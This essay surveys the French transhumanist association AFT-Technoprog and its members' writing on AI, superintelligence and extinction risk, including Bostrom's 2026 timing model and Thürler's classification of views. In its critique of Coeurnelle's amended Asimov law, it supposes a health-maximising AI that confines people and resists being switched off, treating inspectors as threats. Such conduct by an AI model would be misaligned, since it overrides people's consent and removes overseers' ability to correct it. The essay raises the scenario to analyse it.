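# The French Transhumanist Association (AFT-Technoprog) on Artificial Intelligence and Superintelligence

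## The association and its technoprogressive outlook

The Association Française Transhumaniste – Technoprog (AFT) is a French non-profit association whose members want technology to improve the human condition, under democratic control and with equal access. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, such as ageing. The movement took shape in California in the late 1970s and the 1980s. The AFT belongs to technoprogressivism, a later and more left-wing branch, which holds that human emancipation needs both technological progress and democracy.

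Marc Roux and three others founded the association, which has legally existed since 8 February 2010. *Malédiction des objets absents* (Dorthe, 2019), an ethnographic thesis on the French transhumanists, traces the association's origin to a Yahoo mailing list started in November 2007. INSEE's *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2025), an extract from the official French register, still lists the association as active under its full name, "Association française transhumaniste : Technoprog !".

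"Technoprog" has been part of the association's name from the start. Roux later recalled that the founders nearly chose "Association Française Technoprogressiste", but that would have hidden the link with transhumanism. The double name lets members emphasize whichever half suits their audience. They have argued about it ever since, because the word "transhumanist" has a bad reputation in France. One leader complained in 2012 that dropping the word would mean shooting themselves in the foot, while keeping it meant wearing a target on their foreheads. The association eventually kept both halves and dropped only the exclamation mark, which still appears in the register.

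Roux, a historian by training, has been president since the founding. By the time of Dorthe's thesis, he was the only member of the first team still active. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an American think tank, also lists him as chair. Didier Coeurnelle joined soon after the founding and sits on the board. He also co-chairs Heales, a Belgian association that campaigns for longer healthy life, and is active in green politics. In 2016 the two men published a book together, *Technoprog*, which is the fullest statement of their shared outlook from those years.

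The AFT is small. Dorthe joined in 2010 as member number 10; membership had doubled by 2013 and passed a hundred in 2017, when the newsletter went out to 1,152 addresses. Its money comes mainly from subscriptions, which are 30 euros a year for most members. The leaders have discussed private sponsorship since 2012 but put it off every time, for fear that a sponsor would damage their image or distort their message.

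### A transhumanism of the left

In a lecture on 28 January 2017, *Entre le désir d’améliorer l’homme et la peur de le perdre*, Roux (2017) contrasted the AFT with the Californian pioneers. Roux described the early movement as individualist, confident that science could solve any problem, and little concerned with health risks, the environment or social fairness. Its central figure was the philosopher Max More, whose thinking *A French History of Transhumanism* (Deprez, 2021) places in line with anti-statist libertarianism. More's followers, the Extropians, wanted to free individuals from regulation. Technoprogressives want many of the same technologies, but want public authorities to regulate them and everyone to have access.

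The American sociologist James Hughes worked out this position in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Roux sums it up as "a transhumanism of the left". Hughes also led the World Transhumanist Association, an international body that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce had started in 1998 and that later became Humanity+. The organisation had some 2,000 members in the years after Hughes took over. Roux reported that in several internal surveys from those years, more than 40 per cent identified with technoprogressivism. Libertarians were the second-largest current, at around 20 per cent.

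Those figures support only a modest claim, because Roux gave neither the dates nor the wording of the surveys, and they cover people who had joined one organisation under a technoprogressive leader. They also count people rather than measure influence, as Roux knew. In the same lecture he said that the libertarian current had produced the giants of Silicon Valley, and that these companies, through their work on deep learning, robotics and ageing, were mostly the ones making the transhumanism that actually exists. On this account, technoprogressives had won the argument among activists but had very little say over the technology.

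Speaking nearly six years before the release of ChatGPT, Roux also rejected several ideas that outsiders consider central to the movement. As a materialist, he argued that nobody can ever be certain of living forever, because a mind depends on a finite physical support that can never encompass the whole of reality. The AFT does not back cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Roux thought a mind copied onto a machine might be a different person. He was harsher about the technological Singularity, the idea that rapid progress in AI will soon take civilisation past a point beyond which nothing can be imagined. It looked to him mostly like spiritual eschatology, which turned Moore's law, an observation about the growth of computing power, into a mantra.

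Yet he gave the fear of "strong AI" as the best example of how seriously technoprogressives take risk, and credited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with the arguments behind the public warnings of 2015. One can doubt that history follows an exponential curve towards a date in the near future and still think that a machine more capable than its makers would be dangerous whenever it arrived.

Four terms recur in the debate that Bostrom's book helped to start:

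- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people in most or all kinds of intellectual work.
- Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.
- An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.
- AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue.

Roux conceded the critics' main point about inequality, that in a very unequal society the powerful are likely to use any new technology first to entrench their position, and that human enhancement could divide humanity into tiers. He added that this is true of all technology, and that the political question should not be confused with the transhumanist one, which is whether human beings have a fixed essence or are always becoming something else. This separation is convenient for an association whose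 members disagree about politics, but it is a little odd coming from a technoprogressive, since technoprogressivism is meant to connect the two questions.

Roux also said in the lecture that, for many transhumanists, perhaps the greatest hope is to improve human behaviour itself. They argue that aggression, the urge to dominate and limited empathy helped Palaeolithic bands survive, and that neuroscience may one day allow people to adjust these traits. He called this a hypothesis that still needed testing, but suggested that without such a change every revolution might only repeat the last. That suggestion leaves less room for democratic politics than the rest of his case requires.

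### The declaration of 2014

The technoprogressive movement's common principles date from TransVision 2014, a three-day conference in Paris that the AFT sponsored. *TransVision 2014* (2014), an announcement in The Kurzweil Library, billed it as the first international symposium on transhumanism in France. The conference's theme was how "human augmentation" could serve social justice, a question that hardly any earlier international conference on transhumanism had made central.

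Hughes circulated a draft declaration before the conference, where a "technoprogressive caucus" settled the text. *Technoprogressive Declaration* (Hughes, 2014) names the participants as the members of the AFT, Amon Twyman for Zero State and the Institute for Social Futurism, David Wood of the London Futurists, and Hughes himself for the IEET. Hughes published the declaration on 22 November 2014 and invited others to sign. The AFT was the first organisation on the list.

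Hughes's draft named particular animals, such as great apes and dolphins, in its clause on the rights of persons "human or not". According to Dorthe, the AFT's leaders asked for these examples to be cut because they expected ridicule in France. The examples were removed, but the general phrase stayed.

The Technoprogressive Declaration opens by calling the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous". It holds that people can go on freeing themselves from their limits only through both technological progress and democracy. Against libertarians, it insists on good regulation and universal access, because technology left to itself could deepen inequality and add to catastrophic risks. It expresses solidarity with the rest of the left, but complains that movements for freedom and social justice often ignore what technology could make possible. Its more specific demands, on subjects including work,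 research into ageing and existential risk, build on this commitment to technology and democracy. Technoprogressives reaffirmed the declaration in Brussels in 2017, the year TransVision met there.

The signatories hoped for alliances with trade unions, disability groups, campaigners for reproductive rights and several other movements. Dorthe observed that transhumanists regard disability associations and feminists as natural allies, but that, to their surprise, these groups mostly refuse any affiliation with them. Activists from several countries discussed the problem again in Brussels in 2017 but found no solution.

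### Inside the association

Gabriel Dorthe, then a doctoral student in Lausanne, began following the AFT's mailing list in March 2010. Only paying members could read the minutes of the leaders' meetings, so he joined, openly identifying himself as a researcher. A year later Roux invited him onto the leaders' private list. He followed their discussions for about seven years and declined several suggestions that he stand for election. Some academics believed that his subjects were manipulating him. He discusses this problem at length, and his conclusions are critical enough to make manipulation seem unlikely, but he still writes as someone who liked the people he studied and wanted them to find his criticism useful.

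The leading group meets online once a month, usually on a Sunday at 8:30 p.m., and often continues past midnight. Its members live too far apart to meet in person, in places including Brussels, Rennes and the Greek island where Roux has settled. The group rarely holds formal votes. Roux and several others want everyone to give an opinion on everything, even the choice of email software, and one private list of at most eleven people reached 12,014 messages. Far fewer people write for the association, and in 2017 two members, who sign as Alexandre and Terence Ericson, produced more than half of what it published.

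That spring the leaders decided that the AFT needed a slogan. One of them put a list of 21 proposals to an online vote. Eight people took part, and "Pour un transhumanisme solidaire" ("For a transhumanism of solidarity") won. Some leaders who had not voted then asked to do so, and the group held a second ballot on the five most popular proposals. This time 36 per cent of paying members voted, and they chose "Être humain, demain" ("Being human, tomorrow"), which mentions neither technology nor solidarity. Underlying the choice of slogan was a disagreement about whether the association should be on the left at all. Some members found it too left-wing already, and others wanted strict neutrality. Dorthe counts the episode among the AFT's deepest crises, and one leader did not stand for re-election the following year. Technoprogressivism is therefore the association's official line, but not every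 member believes in it.

Dorthe found the transhumanists he met to be more like an audience than like engineers who take their dreams for reality, as critics tend to imagine them. They follow the promises of scientists and companies closely and try to work out what is coming. The devices they own often frustrate them, and interest them mainly as clues to later ones. Dorthe calls these later devices "absent objects", things that do not yet exist but that people expect to transform human life. Members discuss the consequences of such objects before they ask how anyone would make them. They hesitate a good deal among themselves. Roux told Dorthe more than once that he would use more conditionals if he could, but in French public debate people have to be for or against, and they leave out their doubts.

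Dorthe objects that this way of thinking separates technology from the workshops, habits and dependencies in which it would have to exist, and so from ordinary politics. He lists super-powerful AI and the automation of jobs among the announcements that can take over political discussion. He makes the same complaint about many of the AFT's opponents, who argue from the same imagined future. His criticism fits AI less well now, because he finished his research in 2018 and AI has since become something that people use every day, with makers, costs and failures that anyone can examine. His finding that most of these writers are well-read amateurs has held up better, and their texts on AI are best read as political argument about a technology that others build.

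### Three kinds of text

The AFT's website carries collective statements and individual articles side by side, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

The texts that commit the association as a whole include its statutes, which the members vote on, the Technoprogressive Declaration, which the AFT helped to write and then signed, and press releases issued in its name. In the 2017 statutes, the members define their technoprogressivism as a transhumanism attentive to preventing health, environmental and social risks; the clause does not mention AI. The leaders can be firm when they act together, as a press release of March 2018 shows. Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and entrepreneur whom the French media often present as the voice of transhumanism, had written an editorial urging gifted women to have more children. The AFT replied that transhumanists did not wish to be associated with what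 he was now saying.

A text by an officer in his own name, such as Roux's lecture or a book by Coeurnelle, is good evidence of what the leadership thinks, but members have not voted on it and it can depart from the collective line. For example, the declaration calls for reform to speed up the approval of drugs and medical devices, while Roux, in his lecture, asked for far more risk testing before innovative products reach the market. One system could perhaps do both, but the emphasis is nearly opposite, and only the declaration commits the AFT on this point.

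An article by a contributor, even a frequent one, has the least authority. It shows that the association found the piece worth publishing. The site published Dorthe's account of a 2013 futurist conference in New York, though he has never been a transhumanist.

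## Didier Coeurnelle's proposal to direct advanced AI at human health

In June 2015, seven months after the AFT signed the Technoprogressive Declaration, Didier Coeurnelle published a chapter in English called "Longevity, artificial intelligence and existential risks: opportunities and dangers". It is one of eleven essays in *Envisioning Politics 2.0*, a collection from the technoprogressive think tank Transpolitica. David Wood of the London Futurists, who had helped settle the declaration's text, edited the collection.

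Coeurnelle signed the chapter as co-chair of the longevity association Heales, not for the AFT. Most of his activism concerns ageing. According to his lifespan.io profile, *Didier Coeurnelle*, he publishes a newsletter called *The Death of Death* in three languages, helps organise a conference on healthy ageing in Brussels, and has given money to the SENS Foundation, which funds rejuvenation research. He approached AI with ageing already in mind, whereas a later article on the AFT's website starts from the risk of extinction.

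### The argument

Coeurnelle writes that ageing kills about 110,000 people a day, or some 40 million a year. The figure is plausible. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, so ageing would account for roughly two thirds of them. In a talk reported by the French news site Gomet, Coeurnelle put ageing's share of deaths at nine in ten, which fits rich countries better than the whole world. He hopes for a much later death, but told a sceptical young man in the audience that immortality was not conceivable.

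Coeurnelle argues that research on ageing is slow and will stay slow without more AI. He also thinks that AGI is likely within 50 years and that it will be dangerous. Instead of asking for a delay, he focuses on what AI will be used for, and argues that an AI with the goal of prolonging human life would be less dangerous than one with some other goal. He also claims that people who live longer will be more careful and less violent.

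The case for more AI in laboratories does not by itself support building AGI. A program that sorts through candidate drugs needs no general intelligence or goals of its own. If such programs were enough to defeat ageing, nobody would have to take the larger risk of building AGI for the sake of health. Coeurnelle's argument therefore depends heavily on AGI coming anyway. If it does, it is at least better to give it a benign purpose than a military one.

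The claim that longer lives would make people more careful is somewhat plausible, since a person with centuries ahead has more to lose in a war. But if long lives depend on AI, the people who build it will still have short ones, and any caution that longevity brings will come too late to affect how they build it.

### The dangers

Coeurnelle takes the dangers of AI seriously. He lists accidental war and weapons that nobody can call back. He also uses the well-known example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. He considers an AI that sets its own goals as well.

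A health goal helps with only some of these risks. It is aimed at the paperclip case, where a machine does exactly what its makers asked but they asked for the wrong thing. It does little to prevent accidental war, because a medical AI in one country does not disarm a military AI in another. If an AI can replace its goals, a good first goal offers no lasting protection. Getting a machine to adopt a chosen goal and keep it is a large part of AI alignment, and in his proposal Coeurnelle mostly treats that part as solved.

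The chapter also has its own version of a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. In the 2008 original, which Yudkowsky called "Moore's Law of Mad Science", the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The joke is more about people than machines, since better tools reduce the talent needed to cause a catastrophe. It fits Coeurnelle's hope that longer lives will make people gentler, because a world in which almost anyone could cause a disaster would need almost everyone to be careful, though even a large fall in average violence might not be enough.

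### Asimov's first law, amended

Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, from his 1940s science fiction, forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. Coeurnelle rewrites it so that an AI must do all it can for everyone's health and longevity.

The change is bigger than it looks, because Asimov's robot can stop once nobody is in danger, while a machine that must do *all it can* always has another small risk to remove.

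Suppose such a machine has completely defeated ageing, and everyone now has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom puts that rate at about 0.07 per cent a year in developed countries, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Most deaths at that age have external causes, especially accidents, so the machine would next try to reduce the risks from roads, ladders, mountains, alcohol and other people. If it could halve the remaining death rate by keeping everyone indoors under supervision, life expectancy would double to 2,800 years. No remaining medical treatment would add nearly as much, so the machine would have more reason to confine people as its medicine improved.

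A machine that counted only health and longevity would also have a reason to resist being switched off, and it would treat its inspectors as a threat to public health. On Coeurnelle's figure, pausing it for a one-day inspection during the campaign against ageing could result in as many as 110,000 deaths.

Coeurnelle's chapter gives the example of a machine that deals with unhappy people by making them unconscious, which ends their unhappiness but also takes away everything they might have wanted from life. He evidently saw that a machine could defeat the purpose of a well-meant goal by pursuing it literally. But "health and longevity" could be pursued just as literally, since an unconscious person in a well-run hospital can live for a long time.

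He could reply that health means more than survival. Confinement makes people miserable, which is bad for them, and a sensible definition of health would include mental and social well-being. This would rule out the crudest prisons, but not obviously drugs that make people content to stay indoors. Each further revision would also make the goal less like a simple rule and more like a full account of a good life, which the rule was supposed to spare programmers from writing.

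A better reply is to require consent. The AI could look for treatments and offer them, and people would be free to refuse them or to take risks such as climbing. This suits technoprogressives, who think access to technology should widen people's choices, and it would protect unhappy people as well as reckless ones. But most of the safety would then come from the consent rule rather than the health goal. An AI that really respected refusal, including a refusal to let it keep running, would be fairly safe with many other goals too. The health goal would not make an AI safe if it could talk people into anything.

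Coeurnelle could also reply that he claims only that a health-directed AI would be *less* dangerous. An AI that confined people would indeed be less dangerous than one that turned them into paperclips, but permanent confinement, however comfortable, would still be an existential catastrophe. The amended law is unconvincing as a design for a safe machine. The proposal is stronger as advice on where to spend public money and computing power, because that does not depend on a superintelligence obeying anyone.

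### AI in ageing research since 2015

Coeurnelle was partly right on that practical reading. Ageing researchers now use AI widely enough to need surveys of the field. Wilczok (2025), in *Deep learning and generative artificial intelligence in aging research*, lists earlier reviews on the biological hallmarks of ageing and on AI monitoring of older people's health, but finds none devoted to deep learning and generative AI.

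Delphi-2M, a model by European researchers, is one of the better-known results of 2025. It works like a language model but processes sequences of diagnoses instead of words. Live Forever Club, a website for longevity enthusiasts, reports that the model can predict a person's future illnesses up to ten years ahead from ordinary health records. Such forecasts could help doctors choose whom to screen and companies choose whom to enrol in trials, but they do not slow ageing. Delphi-2M also differs greatly from the machine in Coeurnelle's chapter, because it forecasts disease but is not tasked with acting on it.

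Ageing research may be held back more by missing data and slow trials than by a lack of intelligence. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted Haya bint Khaled bin Bandar Al Saud, head of research at the Hevolution Foundation, a nonprofit that funds ageing science, on how narrowly health systems collect data. She said that screening usually starts late in life, while ageing starts very young. A model cannot learn the early course of ageing without data from those years, and collecting it means following people for decades. Clinical trials also take years, which is why Bostrom, who expects a great deal from superintelligence, doubts that systems just short of AGI would quickly lower death rates. Coeurnelle was probably right that AI speeds up research on ageing, but the slowest parts of that research require studying people over long periods.

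### When to build superintelligence

The 2015 chapter discusses both deaths from ageing and the danger of AI but does not calculate how much AI risk would be worth accepting to prevent those deaths. Bostrom does this calculation in a working paper that was circulating by February 2026, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution printed its abstract. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a recent book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering an operation that could kill them immediately.

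In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more with it if the launch goes well. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

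The arithmetic is right, but because the formula uses an average, it gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies as for the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Hardly anyone would accept the second on behalf of humanity, however long the survivors lived. Bostrom allows for some caution in later versions of the model, where each extra year of life counts for less than the one before. This makes the waiting times longer, though not dramatically.

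In practice, the choice is more about when to launch than whether to, and the model is more useful for deciding when. Each year of waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the risk, but people who might have been saved die in that year. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate before the launch, which is 2.5 per cent a year for a life expectancy of 40 more years. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, another year's wait is worthwhile when it will cut that risk by about two percentage points. For a person with a life expectancy of only eight more years, the cut would have to be about ten points.

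The constant rate overstates the harm of short delays. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or less than 0.8 per cent of a world population of some eight billion. With that figure in place of 2.5 per cent, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers a 20 per cent risk by little more than half a percentage point. The lower figure does not hold for long delays, because everyone now alive gets older in the meantime.

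For most settings of the model, the best delay is at most a few years. Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Once AGI exists, researchers can test the real system instead of guessing about it, so he expects safety to improve very fast for some weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year, and slowly after that. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The plan also depends on decision-makers who would hold back a finished system if it failed its tests, even with rivals close behind.

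The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the timeline further. This should trouble technoprogressives, who want both solidarity and precaution. Everyone shares the same launch date, so an earlier launch for the sake of an 80-year-old also exposes a child to its risk. Life expectancy cannot settle whose interest should prevail. Under technoprogressive principles, the public should decide this democratically, but at present a few companies largely decide it.

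Bostrom explicitly limits *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to the interests of people now alive, leaving out future generations. When he posted the paper on a forum, he added that other important factors would also affect the best date overall. In his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that utilitarians should care far more about the safety of technological development than about its speed, because the loss from a delay is small compared with the loss of all future lives. The two papers do not contradict each other, since they consider different people, but neither gives a combined answer for both groups. Despite the 2026 paper's restriction, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He mentions that he is 58 and would like to reach 65.

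Coeurnelle's proposal and Bostrom's model both start from the same deaths. Coeurnelle holds that the goal of saving lives makes the machine safer, which lowers x. Bostrom treats longer life as a benefit of a successful launch, and his formula does not assume that a machine is safer because its builders meant it to cure people. If the objections to the amended law are sound, Bostrom sets out the trade-off more carefully.

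However, Bostrom's model supports a version of Coeurnelle's claim that long-lived people would be more careful, provided they gain their longer lives before superintelligence arrives. Mortal people have a reason to gamble on superintelligence because they are running out of time. Bostrom suggests that if they became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to delay the launch by 50 years, since most of them could still expect to be alive. That extra half-century of safety work would cause no more deaths than a delay of under ten years would today.

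Wood, the editor of the 2015 book, has since argued that funding certain mouse experiments would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The experiments test whether treatments begun in middle age can markedly lengthen the animals' healthy lives. Wood has an interest in this conclusion because he is the part-time executive director of the foundation that runs the experiments. Success in mice would still be far from a treatment for people. But the order he proposes avoids the main weakness of Coeurnelle's plan, because nobody has to trust a superintelligence with human health before finding out whether it is safe.

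## The risk of extinction and how to answer it

The Technoprogressive Declaration devotes only two sentences to existential risk. The signatories promise to join movements working to reduce such risks, to educate them about "emerging threats they don't yet take seriously", and to propose ways new technologies could help. They add that cooperation between countries can meet both natural and man-made threats. The passage does not single out AI and would apply equally well to an engineered virus. The text that Hughes published mentions AI only once, as a cause of job losses.

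Signing committed the AFT to caring about extinction, but not to any view of how likely AI is to cause it or what governments should do. One contributor has since written about those questions at length.

### Thürler's article

Shaïman Thürler posted *Transhumanism and AI: Toward Prosperity or Extinction?* in English on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. His LessWrong user name is Shaiman, and the EA Forum's *Transhumanism* topic page gives his full name and the date, 22 March 2025. Thürler mentions no office in the AFT and explained on LessWrong that he had originally written the piece for the association's website, so it counts as a contributor's article.

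He was replying to a reader who liked the article but thought LessWrong was the wrong place for it, because people there generally knew all this already. In 2014 technoprogressives had expected to teach the movements against existential risk, but those movements no longer needed teaching, at least on AI.

Thürler says transhumanists have no shared view of AI, contrary to the common belief that they are dreamy technophiles who welcome every invention. He sorts their views into five groups.

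Thürler's first group thinks the existential risk is low or nonexistent. His example is Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research who heads Humanity+. Thürler says that people who play down the risk often do not know the field of AI safety, or reject it outright. Ignorance is a poor explanation for Goertzel's view, since he worked with Yudkowsky's institute in the late 2000s and in 2010 published a long essay on why its central argument did not convince him.

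Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, represents those who consider the risk high but worth taking. According to Thürler, Amodei expects AI to bring longer lives and other things transhumanists want, believes superhuman AI is inevitable, and would rather build it himself than leave it to someone less ethical.

The third group regards the replacement of humanity by more intelligent machines as part of the natural order. Thürler names Isaac Asimov, whose first law Coeurnelle had tried to improve, and Google's co-founder Larry Page, who once accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for preferring humans to future digital minds. Thürler objects that the machines might not be conscious, in which case the universe could become what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland without children", full of marvels with nobody to enjoy them. This objection concedes too much, because it would not answer Page if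 the machines were conscious. A technoprogressive could object directly that billions of people would still have died without agreeing to it.

The fourth group, the "effective accelerationists", want technology to advance as fast as possible and humanity to use ever more energy. They borrow from the philosopher Nick Land, who hoped that technology would drive capitalism to its natural end. Their most influential figure is the investor Marc Andreessen, author of the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Thürler finds the movement, which grew out of memes on Twitter, too chaotic to take seriously, but an investor with Andreessen's money can affect the speed of AI development even if the movement is incoherent.

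The fifth and last group, in which Thürler places Bostrom and Yudkowsky, wants to slow down or stop the development of advanced AI. He never formally sides with any of the five groups, but he criticises the first, third and fourth, reports the second without much comment, and presents the fifth as proof that a transhumanist can be cautious. His sympathies are clearly with the fifth, although in his conclusion he calls for safe AI rather than a halt.

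The classification is useful for seeing who has said what, but it mixes answers to different questions. Goertzel's view is about how likely a catastrophe is, and Page's is about whether the end of humanity would be a catastrophe. The others are mostly about what to do. Someone could hold several of these views at once. Andreessen, for example, dismisses the risk and also wants to accelerate AI development.

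Two of the people Thürler used as examples have also changed their positions. In *WHAT IF THE FUTURE DOES NOT NEED YOU ?*, the French commentator Asma Mhalla reported in September 2026 that Amodei was calling for a slowdown. In his recent work on timing, Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly, which brings him closer to the position Thürler attributed to Amodei.

### The two figures

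Thürler writes that AI safety researchers put the probability of AI causing human extinction at 30 per cent on average. The number matches a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but his question was broader than extinction. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical research on AI safety. That would include a permanent dictatorship run by machines as well as extinction. Bensinger wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their average answer was about 30 per cent and the median was 20, so a minority of very worried people pulled the average up.

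People who choose to work on a danger also tend to think it is serious. In a much larger survey from 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their average estimate was about 14 per cent, and the median was 5 per cent. The 30 per cent figure therefore fairly summarises how worried one small group of specialists was in 2021 about a wider class of outcomes than Thürler describes.

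Thürler's figure for Amodei, a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within five years, needs more correction. In a podcast interview in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. He included misuse by people and conflict between states as well as failures of the AI itself. Thürler took the top of the range, narrowed the outcome to extinction and added the five-year limit. In September 2025, after the article appeared, Amodei did settle on 25 per cent, but again for things going very badly in general.

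The corrections do not vindicate the people Thürler argues against, since a 5 per cent chance of losing everything would still justify a great deal of caution. They matter more for the second position, because Amodei looks far more reckless if he is accepting a one-in-four chance that everyone will be dead in five years.

### Did caution about AI come from transhumanism?

Thürler argues that it was mainly transhumanists who started and popularised AI safety. He points out that Bostrom and the roboticist Hans Moravec discussed superintelligence in transhumanist journals in the late 1990s, that Bostrom published a founding text on existential risk in 2002, and that Yudkowsky began as a young man on SL4, a mailing list for advanced discussion of transhumanism. He also argues that every transhumanist ambition becomes pointless if humanity disappears. Finally, he sees a way of thinking common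 to transhumanists and people in AI safety, who consider the long term, follow arguments even when they are counterintuitive, and take seriously what others dismiss as science fiction.

The history is broadly right. *Positive visions for AI*, by Rudolf and Florence, also traces the AI safety movement to Yudkowsky and others on the SL4 mailing list. It adds that the list's members were aiming for an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to hasten superintelligence, and only later concluded that it would probably be lethal by default. So the caution came from transhumanists who had changed their minds. The worry is also older than the movement, since Alan Turing had already predicted that thinking machines would make humanity look feeble.

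The shared mindset explains less, because Goertzel and Page also think about the long term and take science fiction seriously, yet they reached quite different conclusions. Thürler more or less admits this when he warns against assuming that the whole movement shares his concerns. He adds that most AI safety experts today probably do not consider themselves transhumanists.

### The TESCREAL dispute

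Critics of both movements have noticed the same family tree. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism and six related movements:

- extropianism, the libertarian transhumanism of Max More;
- singularitarianism, the wish to bring about the technological Singularity;
- cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through the universe;
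- rationalism, in the sense of the community around LessWrong;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority.

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argued that these movements supply much of the motive for building AGI and that they inherit ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. They also made the engineering argument that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas a tool with a defined purpose can pass or fail a test. In their view, talk of "safe AGI" helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm their products already do.

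Thürler grants that the movements overlap and have common roots. He objects that critics use the label to condemn many schools of thought together without examining any of them. A category that includes both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who want opposite things, seems to him a caricature.

David Wood, one of the declaration's drafters, makes a similar complaint from personal experience in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*. He writes that he is "a T but not an L", meaning a transhumanist but not a longtermist. He compares applying the label to picking a random Muslim and insisting that this person wants apostates dead. But he agrees that Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs should answer for some of their actions.

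Even R.U. Sirius, a sympathetic interviewer, had doubts about how many people accept the whole set of ideas. This was the main question in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, his conversation with Torres. Sirius was a longtime associate of transhumanists and had usually wondered whether the movement's more solemn members were serious.

The acronym TESCREAL largely holds up as intellectual history. Bostrom alone links transhumanism, existential risk and longtermism, and Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, subtitled a study of that movement "Doing transhumanism better". Thürler can hardly reject this history, because his own argument that AI safety has transhumanist origins depends on it. The label is a much less reliable guide to what any given person wants. The AFT, for example, shares Silicon Valley's transhumanism but not its libertarian politics,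 and in 2018 it rebuked Laurent Alexandre for the kind of idea that Gebru and Torres have in mind when they write about eugenics.

Thürler's reply still doesn't address the stronger half of the critique. Yudkowsky and Andreessen do disagree about whether to build superintelligence, but both think it would transform the world, and Gebru and Torres are attacking that shared belief. Thürler also doesn't answer their point about testing. He compares AI safety experts to civil engineers, whom nobody calls "anti-bridge" for making sure that bridges stand up. But a civil engineer knows what load the bridge has to carry, and nobody can write an equivalent specification for AGI. This is a problem for Thürler as much as for the companies.

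Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) reviews five catastrophe scenarios, including the familiar paperclip factory and a nuclear war set off by an algorithm, but suggests that the most credible danger may lie in unemployment, disinformation and social division. This weakens the assumption, which often appears in writing from both sides, that concern about extinction must come at the expense of concern about present harm. Thürler mentions disinformation, cyberattacks and inequality in his opening but hardly returns to them, though as a technoprogressive he had good reason to connect them to the risk of extinction.

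### Implants and smarter humans

The 2014 signatories promised to look for ways technology could reduce existential risk. Thürler rejects the obvious candidate for transhumanists, which is to enhance people until they can cope with AI. Apart from enhancement to compete at work, he discusses two versions of this idea.

One is to merge with AI, which he associates with Musk and the brain implants of Musk's company Neuralink. Thürler first objects that AI will probably surpass humans well before such implants are common. The current state of the devices supports him. Neuralink put its first implant into a patient in 2024, and its early users, who are paralysed, control a computer cursor by thought. The implants are valuable to them but do not make them more intelligent.

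His second objection is that an implant would not protect its owner from a superhuman AI whose goal was to kill everyone, and might give that AI a way into the brain. Defenders of merging would answer that the aim is to leave no separate AI with hostile goals, but connecting a person to a machine does not by itself change the machine's goals. The implant is unnecessary for safety if those goals are already good, and dangerous if they are bad.

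Thürler also appeals to freedom of choice. Technoprogressives want people to be free to enhance themselves or refuse, but those who refuse would fall behind in a society where only people who have merged with AI can keep up. This is his least decisive argument, because many useful technologies put pressure on people who refuse them, and technoprogressives do not usually conclude that nobody should have them. It does rule out making implants humanity's main defence, since everyone would then have to accept one.

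Yudkowsky instead wants to make some humans smarter so that they can work out how to make AI safe, because he thinks the problem may be too hard for people as they are. Thürler rightly does not raise freedom of choice here, since a small group of volunteers might be enough. He again objects on timing, because a genetically enhanced generation would take decades to grow up. Yudkowsky has suggested gene therapy for adults, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but according to Thürler he admits that it is unlikely to work.

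The timing objection is strong if AI development continues at its present speed. But Yudkowsky wants to stop it and use the time gained for enhancement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even that delay might be too short, since a child born in 2027 would be only 13 by then.

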